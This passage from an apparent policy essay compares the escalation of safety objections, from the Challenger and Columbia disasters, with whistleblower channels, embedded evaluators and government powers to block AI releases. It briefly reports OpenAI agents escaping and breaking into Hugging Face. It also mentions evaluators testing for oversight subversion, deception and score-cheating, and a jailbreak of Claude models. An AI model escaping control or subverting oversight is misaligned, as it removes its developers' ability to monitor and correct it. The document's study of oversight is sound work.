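5. Thiokol told Marshall of its new position. Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it.
6. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, did not tell Aldrich or Moore about any of this.

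Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Aldrich and Moore had not known that Thiokol first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They also had not known that damage to the seals had led to a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy had waived six times in a row before this mission.

Reinartz told the commission that he saw no need to go to Level II, because the people responsible had settled the question by agreement. If a concern is escalated only while people still disagree, anyone who can press the objectors' managers into agreeing can also prevent the escalation. A better rule would be to report any recommendation against launching to the top, even if the people who made it later withdraw it, and to include their reason for changing their minds.

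Thiokol's engineers had also presented their evidence badly. Their charts left out the flights without seal damage. According to the commission, seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been well under 1%. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers broke no rules that evening and had gradually come to see seal damage as normal. Her account makes their decision easier to understand, but it strengthens the case for telling Aldrich and Moore, who had not spent years getting used to the damage.

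Another warning did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Aldrich considered this and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, so a contractor that wants to stop a launch should state plainly that it recommends against launching.

### NASA's technical authorities and formal dissent

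NASA strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had not obtained any. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email urging managers to reconsider but never sent it.

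The board recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually set up three such authorities, for engineering, safety, and health, which report separately from the managers who run missions. When a decision involves a risk to human safety, the relevant authority must agree that the risk is technically acceptable, the people who will face it or their representative must consent, and the programme manager must then accept it. Under a rule like this, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint alone.

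NASA's rulebook for missions, *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, also sets out a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or ask for a review at a higher level. In a review, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. They present it to the next level of both the management chain and the technical authority. The dissenter can appeal as far as the office of the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency.

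The joint document prevents two of the failures of January 1986. Managers cannot omit or weaken the objection by summarising it, and engineers have to put their evidence in a form that someone else can check. A programme manager may still go ahead "at risk" during the appeal, though, as long as the next level knows. This is reasonable for a design choice that NASA can reverse later, but the appeal would be useless if the launch were an hour away.

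In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might break off again. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight in July went well, though that doesn't prove the risk was acceptable. Griffin accepted the risk knowing who objected and why, which Moore had no chance to do.

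### Why staff withhold bad news

Even a well-designed escalation procedure depends on people using it. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and many also thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, but these were ordinary workplaces where nobody's life depended on the issue, and the interviewees were admitting to something unflattering.

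People also overestimate their own willingness to speak up. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this at a Dutch university in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter asked 149 students to write a message persuading friends to join a distressing study of sensory deprivation, without mentioning its dangers. The students could also report the study to an ethics committee by dropping an anonymous form in a box. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 65% predicted that they would report it and 4% that they would comply. A company that surveys its staff on whether they would raise a safety concern will probably get equally optimistic answers.

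People who escalate a concern can realistically fear retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 14% of the frauds in other industries but 41% in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. People who go public are not typical of everyone who reports a problem, since those whose managers listen rarely need to go public.

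A low number of reported concerns is weak evidence of safety. Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), expecting better-run units to make fewer. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to 24 per thousand patient-days, and the units with better leadership tended to have higher rates. An observer who didn't know the error rates found that nurses in those units talked about mistakes more openly. Eight units are too few to measure the effect well, but a board that hears of no concerns for a year should ask whether staff feel free to raise them.

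### Reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or under their own names. Anthropic offers more than one recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, to protect the person who made the report from retaliation and to update the board quarterly on all reports, substantiated or not. It must tell the board promptly if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

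The quarterly updates are useful because they let directors see the complaints that management rejected. But an urgent concern reaches directors quickly only after management has confirmed it. Reinartz and Mulloy would not have confirmed the Thiokol engineers' objection, so under this rule it could have taken up to three months to reach the directors.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the safety policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not yet public. The reporting channel seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as staff. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

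This narrow scope matters more now that Anthropic decides case by case instead of promising to pause. If an employee thinks the chief executive and the officer followed every step but still accepted too much risk, the employee has no breach to report. Colleagues can criticise a draft Risk Report, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of NASA's formal dissent, which lets an individual require an answer from someone higher up.

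At OpenAI, any employee may use the company's Raising Concerns policy to report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or a problem with how the company carries it out. The second ground is broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to correct any problems it confirms, but the framework sets no deadline and does not require anyone to tell the board.

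The framework also has a fast track for a risk of severe harm that develops rapidly, for example when staff learn something new about a model's safety. The Safety Advisory Group then handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate. The rule sets no time limit, doesn't specify who may start the fast track, and doesn't require work to stop in the meantime. The fast track only moves a concern through the normal chain more quickly, so it doesn't help if the people in that chain are unwilling to listen.

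Speed and a default matter when a concern is escalated, as the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face show. Staff saw suspicious activity during those weeks but advised that testing could continue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

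### Whistleblower protection in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting information, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

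The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must send a monthly update to anyone who uses it and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. The monthly update is useful because many people stay silent when they expect nothing to happen. Developers have a separate duty to report incidents to the state.

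The act does not protect a salesperson or an ordinary software engineer who comes across a danger, though California's general whistleblower law may help if the company is breaking the law. The act's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and private evaluators such as METR, even when a company has invited those evaluators in.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer can take a concern outside the company without any employee having to become a whistleblower. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the model may already have done harm inside the company. Testing the model alone also won't reveal the company's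 monitoring and procedures, on which much of the risk depends. Apollo argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

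Redactions can still remove important evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

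Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last point is right, and the comparison fails there because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But METR can report a danger without authority over Anthropic, as long as it has access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic could end the arrangement, though doing so just after METR found a problem would alert the public. The social ties are harder to dismiss, since they might affect what METR chooses to look for.

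OpenAI followed with narrower arrangements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead describes a pilot with four assessors, each with an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms:

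| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors to follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
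| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on scores | Six weeks on site |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

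Of the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the most important for escalation bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but an employee who tells Apollo about a hidden danger cannot be sure that the warning will be published, because OpenAI can decline to confirm it and Apollo may find no other proof.

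None of these evaluators can stop a release. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. It can also redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A report published after four months may come long after the release it concerns. For example, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold only two days before releasing it. An evaluator who finds something urgent should therefore be able to take it to a body that can halt the release, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, without first writing a public report.

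### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Relations between staff and evaluators at OpenAI had already become contentious. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

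OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

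The researchers gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to the press about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual explanations differ:

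- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
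- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for how he shared information with METR and sincerely believe the issue was confidentiality, not speaking out. The main dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. On either account, Wang's case has little to do with evaluators.

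The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees believe that a mistake in talking to an evaluator could get them fired, fewer will talk to one. In the earlier example, with a direct channel that works half the time, 70% of concerns reach the top. If fear cuts the channel's success rate to 20%, only 53% do. A company must still be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case.

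SB 53 might not have protected Korbak even if his account is correct, because the act does not list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would help both sides, since the company could then point to the rule that someone had broken. OpenAI could also have its Safety and Security Committee review any proposed dismissal of an employee who is helping an outside investigation. The committee could examine the confidential evidence, and the executives under investigation would no longer decide alone whether the investigators' main contact keeps their job.

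The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. The November agreement kept METR on, but gave it and the other assessors less access than Altman had promised.

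## Governments, regulators and courts

A government can stop a release that everyone inside the company wants, and the company cannot dismiss the government or change its powers. A government can also restrain several developers at once, so it can judge rival models by their combined risk. A single developer's estimate of how much risk its own model adds does not measure that total.

### Four powers a state can hold

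| Power | Who must prove what | If the state is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | The developer must show that the model meets the standard | The model stays off the market |
| Review without power to refuse | Nobody has to prove anything, though the developer must hand over the model | The release goes ahead when the review period ends |
| Order to restrict or withdraw after release | The agency must show a breach or a danger | The model stays on sale |
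| Court injunction | The state must convince a judge that the developer is breaking a legal duty or is about to | The release goes ahead, or the model stays on sale, unless the judge grants a temporary order |

A licensing authority has a veto. A body that can review a release but not refuse it can at most delay it, and one that can order a model withdrawn can reverse its release. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can block a release or reverse one, depending on whether the state goes to court before or after the release.

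An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, though it normally lasts no more than 14 days. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the state generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. The judge also needs a law to enforce, so proving that a model is dangerous won't be enough if no law forbids its release.

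Slow licensing decisions hurt people who would benefit from safe models, while slow withdrawal decisions hurt people harmed by dangerous ones. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, the public loses 1 unit of benefit for each day a safe model is kept off the market, and a dangerous model on sale does D units of harm a day. If officials need T days to reach the right answer, the average loss per model is 0.9T under licensing and 0.1DT under withdrawal. Licensing is therefore better whenever D is above 9, however slow the officials are. This assumes that they are equally slow in both cases and that withdrawal ends the harm. Withdrawal doesn't end the harm if the developer has published the model's weights, which makes the case for licensing stronger.

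### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three main laws on advanced models that lets officials take a model off the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026.

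Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but under Article 93 the Commission can require them to meet their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the only test in the article is the general one that the step be necessary and appropriate.

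A developer that disobeys the Commission's order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, which it might conceivably pay to keep a very profitable model on sale. The order would also cover only the European market, and a model that helps attackers can do so from anywhere.

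Besides protecting whistleblowers, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation but has no power under the act to block a release. A developer that breaks its published promise to hold back a model can be liable for this penalty, but it can amend the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

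New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

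| Law | Main requirement | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Not through a licence, but they can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | No |

Older laws can fill some of the gap. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, seeks an injunction among other remedies, though it came after a break-in. The state laws may also not last. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws on AI.

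### The executive order of June 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the release of AI models. In May 2026 several large companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases, but the reviews could affect how and when models reached the public.

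President Donald Trump put review on a more formal footing with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the postponement to his concern that it could dull America's technological edge. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

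1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in code-breaking and electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
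4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. Officials can therefore review a model but cannot refuse it. The order has no provision for a model that does badly, and the developer can go ahead if officials haven't finished after 30 days. The test for a covered model also leaves out biology, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

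OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed that the order was formally voluntary but set up significant institutional structures, and that it was the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

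On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

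According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, the government's earlier review, which carried no power to block the launch, had not settled whether the safeguards were adequate, and officials reopened that question after hundreds of millions of people had gained access.

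Anthropic is an interested party, and nobody can check its account against the government's reasons because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends companies private letters of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters. They usually restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, and an order against every foreigner was unprecedented.

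The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two new claims in the letter:

- Commerce treated an AI model as a controlled item. An earlier rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing, covered a model's weights but not the model itself.
- Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and a bill pending in Congress would grant it authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.

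A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the government's powers. On 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The models had been restricted for 18 days. Ending an order so quickly makes a ruling on its legality less likely, since courts seldom decide a dispute that is already over.

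On the same day as the partial exemption, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. It said it had shared the partners' names with officials and called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider release. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced another company's models offline.

### Access lists, a private framework and a voluntary accord

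In July the government's role in choosing early users became more controversial. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary. Constantin links the change to a programme called Gold Eagle, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes that programme as a clearinghouse for software flaws, separate from the arrangements for access before release. If the report about the lists is right, the order's joint selection of partners had become closer to a government veto.

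Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and met the companies on the 4th. Fortune (2026) reported that those who attended agreed to the framework, but that the public would not see it. The order had already made the test for covered models classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order had not classified the framework itself, but a White House official said the administration was still not obliged to "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

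Secrecy about the test is reasonable because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the line. That doesn't justify secrecy about deadlines, the form of a decision or how to contest one. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reported that Senate Democrats called the administration's governance of AI "unpredictable". Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while its details stayed confidential.

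By mid-October the White House and some leading companies had publicly released one document, a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. A voluntary commitment gives the state no power to block a release, though it may give officials a text to cite when they ask for a delay.

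### The NSA and cryptography research

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in December the administration asked AI companies to pause research that was not yet part of any release. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration requested the pause partly because it feared China would steal the results. It was unclear whether all the companies complied.

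*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes accounts that it asked companies to pause the research. Both versions might be true if the request came from elsewhere in the administration, or if officials proposed limits that the companies understood as a pause. Without a written decision, outsiders can't tell whether either of these happened.

VandeHei also reports that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime, but names neither the models nor the legal power that officials used. VandeHei still concludes that the co-operation looks like "smart, proactive thinking". That view has some merit, because a public hearing about a weakness in the encryption that banks use could help people trying to exploit it.

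### Whether informal pressure amounts to a veto

Officials who only ask for a delay have no veto, because the developer can still release the model through its usual process. But they may also be able to issue an order. Suppose a developer would lose 1 unit by delaying a model for a month, and 15 units if the government responded to a refusal by forcing the model offline. The developer should agree to the delay if it thinks the chance of that response is above about 7%. After June 2026, a developer could easily think the chance is higher. The government can then get most of what a veto would give it without issuing an order.

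A request differs from a statutory veto mainly in that the developer has nothing to appeal. American courts ordinarily review only final agency actions, and a request usually isn't one. A formal export-control order is also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control act from ordinary judicial review. A company must instead argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike, but this would help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech.

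Developers also have reasons other than fear to agree. They may share the concern, want official help with security, or prefer a short delay to a new law. A company's compliance therefore doesn't show that it had no choice. The July and December reports are consistent with either voluntary or forced compliance, whereas the June letter was plainly compulsory.

On the evidence so far, the government can in practice hold back at least some models, with almost no set procedure for doing so. Nobody outside the government knows what officials must find, how long they may take or who can overrule them. A formal procedure is possible even when the evidence is classified. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an American court, has ruled in secret on surveillance applications since 1978, and judges with similar clearances could review a decision to hold back a model. Critics have often faulted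 that court for hearing mainly the government's side, so the developer should be able to take part in the review.

### Proposals for a legal power to block

Anthropic has put forward the most detailed proposal. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, before the Commerce letter, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such developers would have to publish risk reports every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

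- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional checks on the agency. The agency might have to seek every remedy from a court, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk, and might have to treat equally capable models alike.

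This would give the state much less than a licensing power. The evidence consists largely of documents that the developer publishes at release or twice a year, so the agency would often learn of a danger after the model was already on sale, and its ban would apply only to the next model. If the agency may not act on its own assessment, it also cannot correct the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator missed 20% of dangerous models and the agency's staff could catch half of those, forbidding the staff to act would double the share that gets through, from 10% to 20%. The restriction would leave companies better protected from an agency that invents dangers, which matters most where officials are inexpert or politically motivated.

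Anthropic proposed letting courts block risky AI models in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated 15 October. Newsom had set up a working group in September to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Under Anthropic's proposal, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could order the developer to stop a release, internal use of the model, or further work on it.

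The letter's proposal applies to a model before its public release and covers internal deployment, which most other rules regulate lightly. It puts the burden of proof on the state, which is a problem when testing can neither confirm nor rule out a danger. A judge who requires proof of imminent catastrophe will refuse to stop many models that a licensing authority would block by withholding approval. A statute could reduce this problem by letting the judge order a short pause when the developer can't show that its tests were adequate.

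On 20 October, OpenAI recommended shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. An auditor without access to a court or agency can only persuade the company or inform the public.

Many governments want at least the testing to be compulsory. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before launch, assessment by outside experts with enough access, and common standards. They also suggest that UN members consider a new body to verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

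Mandatory testing is a veto only if a model that fails must stay off the market, and Stanciuc's summary mentions no such rule. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories could bar a developer from their own markets, which would be costly for it, but they have no direct authority over what a company in California or China trains and uses internally.

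### Objections to a state veto

Officials may not know enough to judge an AI system's risks. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models, but its expertise is in codes and cyberattacks, not in pandemics or deceptive models. The Fable episode may be an example. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, the letter removed a widely used product while barely hindering attackers. The usual answer is to build expertise before granting the power to refuse, but a state without that power has less reason to pay for the expertise. Anthropic suggests starting with a lighter arrangement and revisiting it as evaluators improve, which is a sensible compromise, although it leaves the public least protected at the start.

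The harm from delay depends on how officials organise the review. If each review takes 30 days and the developer keeps working in the meantime, the public stays about a month behind. A ten-month review would be much more serious, because many models would be obsolete before anyone could buy them. Delay also holds back defensive uses, such as finding flaws in a hospital's software, which is why the June order provides for early access by trusted partners.

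Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, could work in either direction here. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal's revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small competitors, although they would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous. The private framework of August is more worrying because participating companies know rules that their smaller rivals may not. According to reports cited by Mayer Brown, the Commerce letter followed another US company's complaint to senior officials. The complaint may have been sincere, but when officials act quickly on such complaints and publish nothing, companies have an incentive to complain about competitors.

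The most basic objection is that officials could use a blocking power to punish a company for other reasons. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. There is no proof of this, but the government cannot refute it either, because the order was unpublished and had no stated standard.

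Londono's argument is convincing against the powers the government already uses, but weaker against a new statute, because the absence of one did not prevent the June letter. Officials used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes and largely shielded from review. A law that listed the grounds for blocking a model, required reasons and allowed a rapid appeal would limit officials more than the present arrangement does, provided it also stopped them from using export controls to get round it. If it only added another power, Londono would have more reason to worry. Anthropic, whose models were taken offline, drew much the same distinction at the time. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

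### Errors in drug approval

Drug approval is the best-studied system of licensing before release. In the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that a new drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency usually aims to complete a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. For most new drugs, this period starts after a 60-day filing period. If the agency misses its target, the drug stays off the market.

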